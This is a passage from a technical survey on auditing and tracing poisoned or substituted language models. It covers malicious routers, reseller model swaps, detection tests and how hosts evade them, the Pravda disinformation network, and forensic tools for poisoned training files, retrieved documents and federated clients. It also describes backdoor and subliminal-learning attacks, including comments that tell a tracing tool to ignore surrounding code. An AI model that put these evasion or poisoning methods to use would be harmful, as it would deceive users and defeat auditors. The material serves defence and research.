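Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free routers and found nine that injected malicious code. Two routers used triggers to evade detection, and seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. Since no provider signs its answers so that clients can detect changes, the auditor should send the same request straight to the provider and compare the answers. Repeating the test on both the original account and a new one is worthwhile, in case the router waits for a certain number of requests before tampering.

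Resellers can also swap the model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where they send requests. They tested 24 endpoints from three resellers using fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's answers to selected questions with those of known models. Eleven failed, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

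Zhang and colleagues caution that a drop in accuracy shows an endpoint behaves differently, but not why. A fingerprint match with a different model is evidence of a swap, but not proof, and it doesn't establish what the operator intended.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted reference and to the suspect endpoint, collects several answers to each, and asks whether answers from different endpoints are less alike than answers from the same one. For a single prompt, the statistic is

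D = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

- W₁ is the average similarity between two different answers from the reference.
- W₂ is the same average for the suspect endpoint.
- B is the average similarity between one answer from each.

D estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions where two answers have the same token, or the same character if the API returns only text. When there are several prompts, the auditor compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the results.

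Suppose a prompt for a colour returns "red" three times and "blue" once from the reference, and "red" once and "blue" three times from the suspect. A match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0. Three of the six pairs within each sample match, so W₁ and W₂ are both 0.5. Six of the 16 pairs across the samples match, so B is 0.375 and D is 0.25.

To see whether 0.25 is unusual, the auditor pools the eight answers and splits them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 splits, 34 give a D of at least 0.25, so the p-value is 34/70, or 0.49. Four answers from each endpoint are far too few to detect a difference of this size. With 40 from each in the same proportions, D is 0.48 and the p-value is below 0.0001. For larger samples, a computer can try a thousand random splits instead of all of them.

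In simulations with 25 Wikipedia prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. Compression here means quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save money.

The test detected fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more than half the time after just 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A host that fine-tuned a trojan into a model might therefore leave traces in ordinary answers, but a small edit to the weights, as in the Lazarus attack, might leave none.

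The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon Bedrock's four, while all those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. (Liang co-founded Together, but the team shared no results with it before publication.) Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. These results don't show that anyone planted a trojan or poisoned a model, because ordinary cost-cutting can produce the same differences.

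### How substitution escapes these tests

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses how a host might try to cheat undetected by compressing the model, replacing it on only some requests, sending benchmark questions it recognises to the real model, or restricting the information it returns. A host that recognises the auditor's prompts can defeat any test that uses them, so the auditor should write new ones that resemble ordinary traffic.

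Partial replacement is hard to catch for a mathematical reason. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes such an endpoint as a mixture in which a share ε of requests goes to another model. If P is the distribution of answers from the advertised model and R that of the substitute, the endpoint's distribution is

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

The difference between Q and P is ε times the difference between R and P. D estimates a squared distance, so it scales with ε². If the host diverts one request in ten, D is 1% of what it would be after a complete swap.

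Honest hosts also differ in temperature, default instructions and penalties for repeated words. Gao and colleagues' test checks whether two distributions are identical, so a difference in any of these settings can make an honest host fail. Raising the threshold to allow for these differences makes real substitution harder to detect. The API-TAIL researchers did this with Gao and colleagues' test and a newer one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), and neither detected any cases in which the host diverted 10% of 200 requests.

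API-TAIL looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. It needs only text from the endpoint, but the auditor must run the advertised model's weights on other hardware. For each answer, it computes

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √Σvₜ

Here sₜ measures how unexpected the answer's t-th token is under the advertised model, Hₜ is the expected value of sₜ if the token were sampled from that model, and vₜ is the variance of sₜ in that case. API-TAIL picks the temperature that brings the average z-score closest to zero, which corrects for most differences in settings. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with those from set-ups that really serve the advertised model.

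With 200 requests, API-TAIL detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases, and flagged none of 26 honest endpoints more than 6.9% of the time. But it never detected the substitution in one deployment, where an older Qwen model stood in for a newer one under default settings. An auditor might also use the z-score on the payload itself. If the faulty login code is very improbable under the published weights, even with the trigger in the prompt, something else probably produced it. The API-TAIL paper does not test this use.

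Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model such as Claude, so they have to use the developer's own endpoint, or an earlier sample from it, as the reference. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an agent chooses instead of what it writes, and *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also tries to name the substitute, but it can only choose from a list of candidates.

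A trojaned endpoint can pass all these tests, because the test prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. The auditor also needs to send the confirmed trigger to each endpoint.

### Separating the host from the developer

Several companies often serve the same open-weight model. The auditor can send the trigger and its controls to each of them and to a copy of the published weights on a rented machine:

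| Where the payload appears | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| At one outside host only | That host's instructions, filters, routing or altered weights |
| At the developer's endpoint only | The way the developer serves the model, or a different version of the weights |
| At every host and on the separate copy | The published weights |
| At every host but not on the separate copy | A shared instruction or router, or different settings on the copy |

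The settings should match as closely as possible across hosts, because a temperature change alone can hide a weak trojan. Running an identity test on each host first also helps, because a clean answer from a host that has altered the model is weak evidence about the original weights.

DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave unusual answers on subjects sensitive in China, but these did not appear in the copy on Amazon Web Services, which suggests a difference between the hosts or between the versions they used. CrowdStrike, however, found insecure code when it ran the open weights itself, so that effect, if it is real, comes from the weights and not from DeepSeek's servers.

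An auditor can compare a closed model's behavior across the cloud companies that offer it, but has no separate copy of the model. If the payload appears on all of them, it could come from the weights or from an instruction the developer gave every host.

### What hardware attestation would add

Attestation would replace part of this statistical argument with a direct check. It uses an enclave, a protected region of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or change. Xie and colleagues describe how it works:

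1. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the exact software loaded into the enclave.
2. It signs the hash together with a fresh random number and the key for the current connection, so nobody can reuse an old signature.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. If they match, the client sends its request.

AEGIS puts the part of a router that handles messages into an enclave. It adds about six milliseconds per request and blocked all four kinds of router attack it was tested against. It shows that the router passed messages on unchanged, but it assumes that the provider and model are honest.

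The hash would also have to cover the weights, the system prompt and any filters to rule out the model's host as the source. Even then, attestation would only prove which software and weights ran, so it would not detect a trojan in the published weights. Physical attacks on the hardware can also leak data from an enclave. The larger obstacle for an outsider is that the host has to agree to attestation.

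Other ways to verify an answer also need cooperation. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests of whole distributions from tests in which the auditor and host share a random seed, the number that determines which tokens the model samples. With the same seed and weights, an auditor could regenerate an answer and compare it token by token. A mathematical proof of each computation would be stronger, but Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

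### From the developer's training to outside data

Once the published weights are the likely source, an outsider can compare stages of training. Some developers release a base model, which has finished pretraining, along with the chat model they made from it. If the base model already continues the trigger with the payload, pretraining is the likely source. If only the chat model does, fine-tuning or human feedback is more likely, though later training can also bring out behavior that the base model rarely showed.

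Tracing a behaviour to the training data still doesn't show whether the developer or someone else planted it, because the developer chose the data but other people wrote most of it. Similar behaviour in models from unrelated companies might suggest a common source on the web. But Finlayson warns that models with similar data and designs can look identical even if neither was copied from the other.

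A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to the cause of its behavior. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested open-weight models on Russian disinformation and found that the training texts, the languages covered and the format of the prompt mattered more than where a model came from. NYU News' *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* (2026) describes research linking state-coordinated media in training data to a model's political answers, especially in the country's own language. A model can therefore pick up a government's views from ordinary web pages without its developer intending it.

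### Testing for a document in the training data

Membership inference is the attempt to work out whether a model trained on a particular document. Most methods look for signs of memorisation. A model tends to assign high probability to text it has seen, so a simple test flags documents whose tokens have a high average probability. Another test looks at the least likely tokens, because memorised text should contain few with very low probability.

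Finlayson gives two reasons why it is difficult to tell whether a model was trained on a particular document. A good model assigns high probability to all ordinary writing, not just its training data, and it doesn't memorise every document. Both problems get worse with large training sets. A standard news report will get a high probability because the training set contains thousands like it, while an unusual page that appeared only once may have hardly any effect on the model.

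Even a weak test of whether a model trained on a document can seem convincing when an investigator combines results from many documents. Suppose the test flags 60% of 1,000 suspected documents and 50% of 1,000 others. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap. But the gap could exist because the suspected documents are older, more popular or simpler, even if the model trained on none of them.

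*Cloze Encounters* addresses this problem using books. The researchers removed names from passages and asked GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models to fill them in. Only some of the books were in Books3, a collection of pirated texts. A famous book might be in Books3 and also have its characters' names all over the web, so simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the effect of Books3. To avoid this, they used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a book is in the collection but should not otherwise affect what the models know about it.

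An investigator can give a base model the opening of a document and see whether the model continues it word for word. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 405B Base and an article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine. The model reproduced the article almost exactly. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023.

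The same test failed on Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, and the test can't distinguish the two. Reproducing a long, distinctive passage word for word is strong evidence that a model saw it, but failing to do so is weak evidence that it didn't.

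### Random marks

A publisher can avoid most of these problems by preparing before the model is trained. Suppose it generates 1,000 random strings of the same length, picks one at random to include in its pages, and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the publisher measures the probability the model assigns to each string.

If the model never saw the published string, that string is as likely to score best as any of the other 999, so a best score gives p = 0.001 and rank r gives p = r/1,000. This works for any model because the randomness comes from drawing the string. The publisher has to fix the scoring rule beforehand and account for repeated tests. If one string is tested on 50 models that never saw it, the chance of at least one false positive at p = 0.001 is about 5%.

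The test works best with an API that returns the probability of every token in text the publisher supplies. A list of the 20 most likely tokens is usually too short, because the next token of a random string is unlikely to be on it unless the model has memorised the string well.

If the API returns only text, the publisher can ask the model to complete the string, which again requires strong memorisation. It could also spread many small marks across different pages. For example, the publisher could flip a coin to choose between two harmless wordings on each of 100 pages, then show the model both versions of each page and ask which one appeared. A model that had never seen the pages would get 65 or more right only about 0.2% of the time. Search must be off in all these tests, or the model may find the page.

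A positive result shows that publishing the mark caused the model to favour it, but not that the rest of the page caused the bad behaviour. A marked page might contain the same faulty login check as the coding assistant's answers, but the model could have learned that flaw from hundreds of tutorials. Establishing the cause would require retraining the model without the page, which an outsider can't do. Copies of the page carry the mark too, so the model may have read it on another site. A suspicious page can't be tested this way unless it was marked before the model trained on it.

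### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites (one in English averaged 955 visitors a month), yet the network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. This mismatch led researchers to suspect "LLM grooming", an attempt to influence chatbots by filling the web with text that they will retrieve in searches or be trained on.

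NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found a much lower rate:

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
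|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45, covering 15 false claims | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The rates for links are much closer than the rates for false claims, which suggests that the prompts and scoring explain much of the disagreement. NewsGuard tested each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Its overall figure therefore doesn't show what an ordinary user asking a neutral question would see. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues criticise both choices and note that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts.

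They acknowledge that their own study is small. Its 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, each tested eight times on each of four chatbots. Of the 21 answers that supported false claims, 14 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only four answers used a link to the network to support a claim, and most of the other answers that linked to it questioned or rejected the claim.

The deeper dispute is about what causes the links. Alyukov and colleagues think the links come from "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched stories on the network's sites. They argue that if grooming had worked, links would have appeared across a wider range of questions.

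That argument is too strong, because an attacker could fill such gaps on purpose. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids, and Lawfare also says disinformation can exploit them. A chatbot may use a page because little else covers the topic, even if a deliberate campaign put the page there. Alyukov and colleagues do show that the effect was narrow in their tests, which matters for how worried users should be.

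Neither study separates retrieval from training. NewsGuard describes the campaign as an infiltration of "retrieved data", and a link to a recent article is good evidence that a chatbot found it through search. But NewsGuard claims that 3.6 million articles are now "incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, though its audit found links to only 92. Alyukov and colleagues used ordinary web interfaces, most of them connected to search, so their low rates don't rule out any effect the network has had on training.

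There is less evidence about training. DFRLab found about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It concludes that this will "almost certainly" skew future models, but it couldn't test that because most of the articles appeared after December 2023, the knowledge cutoff of the Llama model it used. Developers also don't necessarily train on every page in Common Crawl. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for instance, reports that the network's domains were filtered out before training.

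DFRLab also cites the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but training a model to write gibberish after a trigger is a different task from changing its output about a war that thousands of other pages describe.

An investigator could ask the same neutral questions with search on, with search off, and with search on but the network's domains blocked. If the false claims appeared only when search could reach those sites, retrieval would be the likely route. If they persisted with search off, the next step would be to test whether a recent open base model could complete articles found only on the network. That would be difficult because the sites mostly copy other outlets, so a model that recited an article might have learned it from one of those outlets, such as RT.

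The evidence about who runs the sites came from Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign interference, rather than from chatbots. According to NewsGuard, Viginum traced the sites' administration to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

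## Tracing a bad output to training examples or retrieved documents

An outsider who has confirmed a trojan can't search the training data for the cause, but the provider often can. The outsider only needs to send the provider the prompt and the bad output. For the coding assistant, these are the file containing the customer's name and the faulty login check the model wrote.

### How CodeTracer searches fine-tuning files

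Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, built a tool called CodeTracer for models that complete code. It needs the reported prompt and completion and the stored fine-tuning files, but not the model's weights. It works as follows:

1. **Describe the flaw.** A separate language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the report and writes a structured description. This gives the type of vulnerability, the unsafe code in a standard form, the ways an attacker might disguise it, and the suspicious snippet itself.
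2. **Search for similar code.** CodeTracer splits every training file into functions. A smaller model, UniXcoder, turns each function and the reported snippet into vectors. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files that score highest for similarity.
3. **Judge each candidate.** GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour. CodeTracer flags every file that gets a yes.

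The similarity score for a file d is

H(c, d) = maxᵢ sim(f(c), f(dᵢ))

Here c is the reported snippet, dᵢ is the i-th function in the file, f gives UniXcoder's vector for a piece of code, and sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The score uses the most similar function because a payload may take up only a few lines of a long file. If the score were the average, a poisoned file with similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 would score 0.47 and rank below a harmless file with three functions at 0.5. With the maximum, the poisoned file ranks first.

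The description helps when the attacker has disguised the code. In one example, the completion loads a web-template library under another name. GPT-4.1 reduces this to the plain unsafe call, so it can still recognise a training file that hides the library's name differently. Without the description, CodeTracer missed 31% to 51% of the poisoned files.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned code models on 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub and 20 poisoned ones. One attack, TrojanPuzzle, makes seven variants of each poisoned file, so it used 140 poisoned files. They tested eight attacks with the same three vulnerabilities that Yan and colleagues used for CodeScan. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while ten other tracing methods missed between 17% and 100%. Most of the ten were designed for other tasks, such as tracing retrieved text, so their poor results are not very surprising.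 CodeTracer took 47 seconds and cost $0.33 per reported completion.

### Twenty poisoned files among 80,000

Finding nearly all the poison is only half the job. A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds low, but on 80,000 clean files it would produce 80 false flags, four times the number of poisoned files. CodeTracer does somewhat better than that:

| | Poisoned files | Poisoned files found | Clean files flagged | Share of flags that were right |
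|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven attacks, average | 20 | About 20 | 44 (range 25 to 72) | 31% |
| TrojanPuzzle, average | 140 | About 137 | 40 (range 28 to 52) | 77% |

The paper rounds all these false-positive rates to 0.00. For most attacks, though, about two flagged files in three were innocent.

The limit of 500 candidates reduces the number of false flags, since GPT-4.1 never reads the other files. It flagged about 9% of the clean files it read. Many of these probably contain the flaw, because careless programmers also write insecure code and CodeTracer tells GPT-4.1 to check only whether a file has the same unsafe behaviour. A provider could shorten the list by looking for files that also contain something from the reported prompt, such as the customer's name.

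CodeTracer also worked with 8 million clean files, missing at most 2% of the poisoned files. The paper again reports a false-positive rate of 0.00, but with so many clean files, the rate would round to zero even if GPT-4.1 had flagged all 500 candidates.

Rounding causes a more serious problem in another test, in which researchers planted four attacks in the same model and traced a completion that only one of them had caused. CodeTracer found at least 98% of the responsible files, with a false-positive rate of 0.00. If each attack had 20 files, flagging all 60 files from the other attacks would add less than 0.1 percentage points to that rate, which could still round to 0.00. The result therefore doesn't show that CodeTracer can tell one attack's files from another's.

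In tests limited to the web-template flaw, attackers who knew how CodeTracer worked gained little. Padding the malicious function with unrelated code raised the share of files CodeTracer missed to 5%. Adding comments that told the reader to ignore the surrounding code raised it to 2%. CodeTracer also missed 2% when the flaw was spread over several functions that were harmless on their own.

Dishonest reports are harder to deal with because someone could invent a bad completion that resembles a rival's code, and CodeTracer might then flag the rival's files. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review each report. The provider should also run the reported prompt on its own model several times to see whether the bad completion appears.

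### Tracing by effect on the model

An older method looks at how training examples affected the model instead of what they contain. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed it for models that classify images or malware. It starts with all the training data and discards innocent groups until only the poison is left:

1. For each example, compute the gradient that would push the model towards a "nothing learned" answer, in which every class is equally likely. This estimates how the weights would change if the model forgot the example.
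2. Split the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster while keeping what it learned from the rest. This is called unlearning.
4. Give the copy the input that caused the reported error. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, treat the forgotten cluster as innocent and discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no cluster can be split or discarded.

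The test in step 4 is

ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

where F is the original model, F⁻ the copy, xₐ the reported input and yₐ the wrong answer. The loss ℓ is lower when the model is more confident in yₐ. Forgetting clean data should leave the attack as strong as before, or make it stronger, while forgetting the poison should weaken it.

The method works on groups of examples because a single poisoned example usually has little effect. Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions, which estimate each example's contribution separately. On a small image dataset, precision and recall were below 69%. On the much larger ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards.

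Across all the attacks tested, at least 98.4% of the examples that Poison Forensics flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. Much of the difference between that 98.4% and CodeTracer's 31% comes from the amount of poison. In one test, 5,000 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and the reported figures imply about 25 false flags among the 45,000 clean images. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.055%, the same as CodeTracer's average, but 25 false flags make up a small share of all flags when there are 5,000 poisoned images to find.

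Poison Forensics needs the weights, the training setup and enough computing power to calculate a gradient for every example and then unlearn whole clusters. A company that fine-tuned a closed model through another firm's service has only the stored text, so it can't run the method. When Gao and colleagues adapted Poison Forensics to their code models, it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. They think this is because poisoned code looks too much like clean code to form a separate cluster.

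### Tracing retrieved documents

Tracing is much easier when the payload came from a retrieved document, because only the few texts in the prompt could have supplied it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool for this called RAGForensics. It retrieves the five texts closest to the user's question and asks a language model whether each one tries to induce the reported answer. It removes any text the model flags, retrieves more, and stops when it has five unflagged texts.

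The tests covered three sets of questions and three attacks, with five poisoned texts per question. The method missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones it checked. At a 2.7% false-positive rate, checking 80,000 clean files would produce 2,160 false flags. Checking only five clean texts per investigation would produce about one false flag in every seven investigations.

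In a later study by some of the same researchers, *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), RAGForensics did much worse against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. On two sets of questions, it missed between 54% and 87% of the poisoned texts. The researchers blame instructions in those texts for misleading the model that judged them.

Their replacement, RAGOrigin, ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and takes them five at a time. It gives each batch to the model and stops once half the batches no longer produce the bad answer. It then scores each text u in those batches:

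R(u) = [E(u) + S(u) + G(u)] ÷ 3

- E is the similarity between the text and the question, as the retriever measures it.
- S is how well a small language model predicts the question after reading the text.
- G is how well that model predicts the bad answer after reading the text and the question.

RAGOrigin puts the three measures on the same scale, then divides the texts into two clusters by score and flags the higher-scoring one. Across five sets of questions, it missed under 1% of the poisoned texts and flagged at most 3% of the clean ones. But one cluster always has higher scores, even if nothing is poisoned, so the provider needs other evidence that poisoning caused the bad answer.

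RAGForensics suggests removing the flagged texts and asking the question again. If the bad answer remains, it attributes the mistake to the model itself. That inference is risky, because the answer would also remain if the tool had missed a poisoned text, as it often did in the later study. Asking the question with no retrieved texts would be a safer check.

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces a bad answer to a particular passage within a document. The system logs the exact text that went into each prompt. When someone reports a bad answer, it hides a suspicious passage and reruns the prompt with everything else unchanged. If the bad answer disappears, the passage probably helped cause it. The provider can then delete one planted sentence and keep the rest of a useful page.

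These methods all start from a reported answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, a detector that looks for planted answers without a report, and finds that it detected poison better than RAGForensics.

### Poison that looks nothing like the payload

CodeTracer relies on poisoned files containing something like the payload. RAGForensics relies on a similar assumption, since its judge searches for texts that lead towards the reported answer. This assumption can fail for training data because of subliminal learning, reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

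*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove any visible reference to cats, then fine-tune a "student" copy of the same original model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, even though a search for training examples about cats would find nothing.

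According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have since used it to pass on trojans, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new kinds of training task. The student doesn't always pick up the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), some teachers with a favourite colour passed on a preference for a different one. An investigator who knew exactly how the student behaved could therefore be wrong about what the teacher had been told.

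The original effect usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model. When researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, the trait almost disappeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, providers that train all of a model's weights should face less risk.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that training data can pass a preference between models that don't share a base model. They told Google's Gemma 3 to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to about 52,000 everyday prompts. They then removed every answer in which a word filter or a language model found a trace of the target. One remaining answer describes an API as "A software intermediary." GPT-4.1 still picked up the preference when trained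 on the filtered data.

The researchers then gave a filtering model a full description of the attack and its target, and had it search the poisoned data. In a separate test, another model reworded every answer. The last three columns show how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training:

| Target | Poisoned answers the filter caught | After removing a random 10% | After filtering | After rewording |
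|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made the models more likely to favour Catholicism. A provider that searched its data for Catholicism would find only innocent examples, because the attackers had removed every mention of it from the poisoned ones. A similarity search could therefore miss the attackers and implicate people who supplied innocent examples.

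This attack needs far more poison than the attacks CodeTracer was tested against. The main experiments poisoned every training example. Success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, with 2,000 out of 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so twenty files among 80,000 would probably do nothing. The attack was used to instill preferences, and the researchers didn't test whether it could make a model write insecure code. CodeTracer's assumption is therefore reasonable for a specific flaw planted with a few files, but much weaker for a bias introduced by someone who supplied a large share of the data.

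Some newer methods look for subliminal traits without relying on the data's meaning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes how to identify the trait from changes in the student's weights. It also cites earlier work showing that the effect depends on a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen different ones. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly prevents the transfer. But to find them, a provider would need a good idea of which model produced the data and which traits to compare.

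### Removing the suspects and training again

The strongest evidence against a set of examples is that the behaviour disappears when the provider trains the model without them. This test doesn't depend on what the examples look like. It does need a control, since any retraining can change a model a little. Let D be the full training set, S the suspected examples and R a random set of similar examples of the same size. If A is the attack success rate after training, the effect of the suspects is

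A(D without R) − A(D without S)

Gao and colleagues report results close to this comparison. In one test, the attack worked on 85% of prompts. It worked on 2% after the researchers removed the files that CodeTracer had flagged, but on 77% when they instead removed the files that RAGOrigin had flagged. RAGOrigin had flagged 96 clean files and only about four of the 20 poisoned ones, so removing roughly a hundred mostly clean files made little difference.

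Even a result this clear doesn't show that every removed file contributed to the trojan. In the same test, CodeTracer had flagged 32 clean files along with the poisoned ones. A provider could restore a group of files whose role is uncertain and retrain the model. If the trojan doesn't return, those files can't produce it without the other removed files.

If the behaviour survives, the removed files may still be poisoned, because the remaining poison can be enough to cause it. In another of the CodeTracer tests, the adapted version of Poison Forensics found 83% of the poisoned files and missed three or four. After the files it found were removed, the attack still succeeded 20% of the time, down from 65%. If two suppliers had each contributed enough poison to plant the trojan alone, removing one supplier's data might change almost nothing. The provider would have to remove both sets together,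 then add each back separately.

Repeated training runs on the same data can also produce widely different results, as they did for Hu and colleagues' largest agent. A fall from 60% to 40% after removing some files could easily be chance, so the provider should train several models with the suspect files and several without them.

Retraining without the suspected examples is affordable for a fine-tuning set of 80,000 files, but few providers would repeat the pretraining of a large model to investigate one report. They could train a smaller model on the same data, although it may not learn the same trojan. They could also make the original model unlearn the suspected examples, but the result only approximates a model trained without them.

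The same kind of test takes seconds for retrieved documents, because the provider only has to remove a document and ask the question again. When no single training example looks suspicious, as in *Phantom Transfer*, it makes more sense to remove one supplier's whole contribution at a time.

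## Tracing poisoning to a particular client

A provider can remove one supplier's whole contribution only if it knows who supplied what. The word "client" covers four kinds of supplier or user, and each leaves a different record:

| Client | Record that could link the client to the behaviour | What an API-only investigator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Participant in federated learning, in which each party trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the weights | The participant's updates, if the server stored them | Nothing |
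| Fine-tuning customer | The uploaded files, and the account and job that produced the model | Their own files and jobs |
| Person whose ratings or chats train the model | The prompt, answer, rating and account | Their own ratings |
| User who sends the trigger | The request log | Their own requests |

As with training examples, the provider therefore has to do the tracing.

### Scoring each participant's influence

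In federated learning, a server sends a shared model to every participant. Each trains a copy on its private data and returns the change in the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates and starts another round. Hospitals could train a model together this way without exchanging patient records, but a dishonest participant could poison its data or tamper with its update.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, describe FLForensics, which looks for the attackers after someone reports an error. By default, the server saves the shared model and all the updates every ten rounds. If the reported input is x and the wrong answer is y, participant i gets the score

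sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ · ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ)ᵀ gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

- wₜ is the shared model at saved round t, and gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the participant's update.
- ℓ is the loss, which is low when the model is confident in the wrong answer, and ∇ℓ is its gradient.
- αₜ is the learning rate, which sets how far each round moves the model.

Each term estimates how much the update lowered the loss, so a participant who made the wrong answer more likely gets a positive score.

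Honest participants can score highly too. If the wrong answer is "cat", someone whose data is mostly cat photos will push the model towards "cat" on every input. FLForensics therefore computes another score, s′ᵢ, with an unrelated input such as random pixels in place of x. The owner of the cat photos scores highly on both inputs, but an attacker scores highly only on the reported input.

The server then decides whom to accuse:

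1. Group the participants by their two scores with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
2. Keep the clusters whose average s is above zero.
3. Divide each remaining cluster's total s′ by its total s. Compute the same ratio for all these clusters together.
4. Accuse every cluster whose ratio is no higher than the combined one. Apply the same limit to participants who don't fit any cluster.

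Suppose the attackers average 2 for s and 0.2 for s′, and an equal number of cat-photo owners average 2 for s and 1.8 for s′. The ratio s′/s is 0.1 for the attackers, 0.9 for the owners and 0.5 for the two groups combined, so the server accuses only the attackers.

Under this rule, the server will accuse someone if any cluster has a positive average, even over an ordinary mistake. This is because the combined ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one cluster always falls at or below it. In one test where the trigger was too small to work, FLForensics accused 10 of the 80 honest participants and none of the 20 attackers.

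Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether s and s′ are similar in every cluster, which would suggest an ordinary error. This check correctly classified 96% of 50 errors caused by an attack and 98% of 50 ordinary errors.

### What FLForensics proves, and how well it works

The theorems state that attackers score at least as high on s as honest participants who have few examples of y, and that s′ − s is no larger for an attacker than for any honest participant. They rest on these assumptions:

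- At every saved round, an attacker's update leaves the loss on the reported error no higher than an honest update would.
- For a normal input whose correct answer is y, an honest update leaves the loss no higher than an attacker's would.
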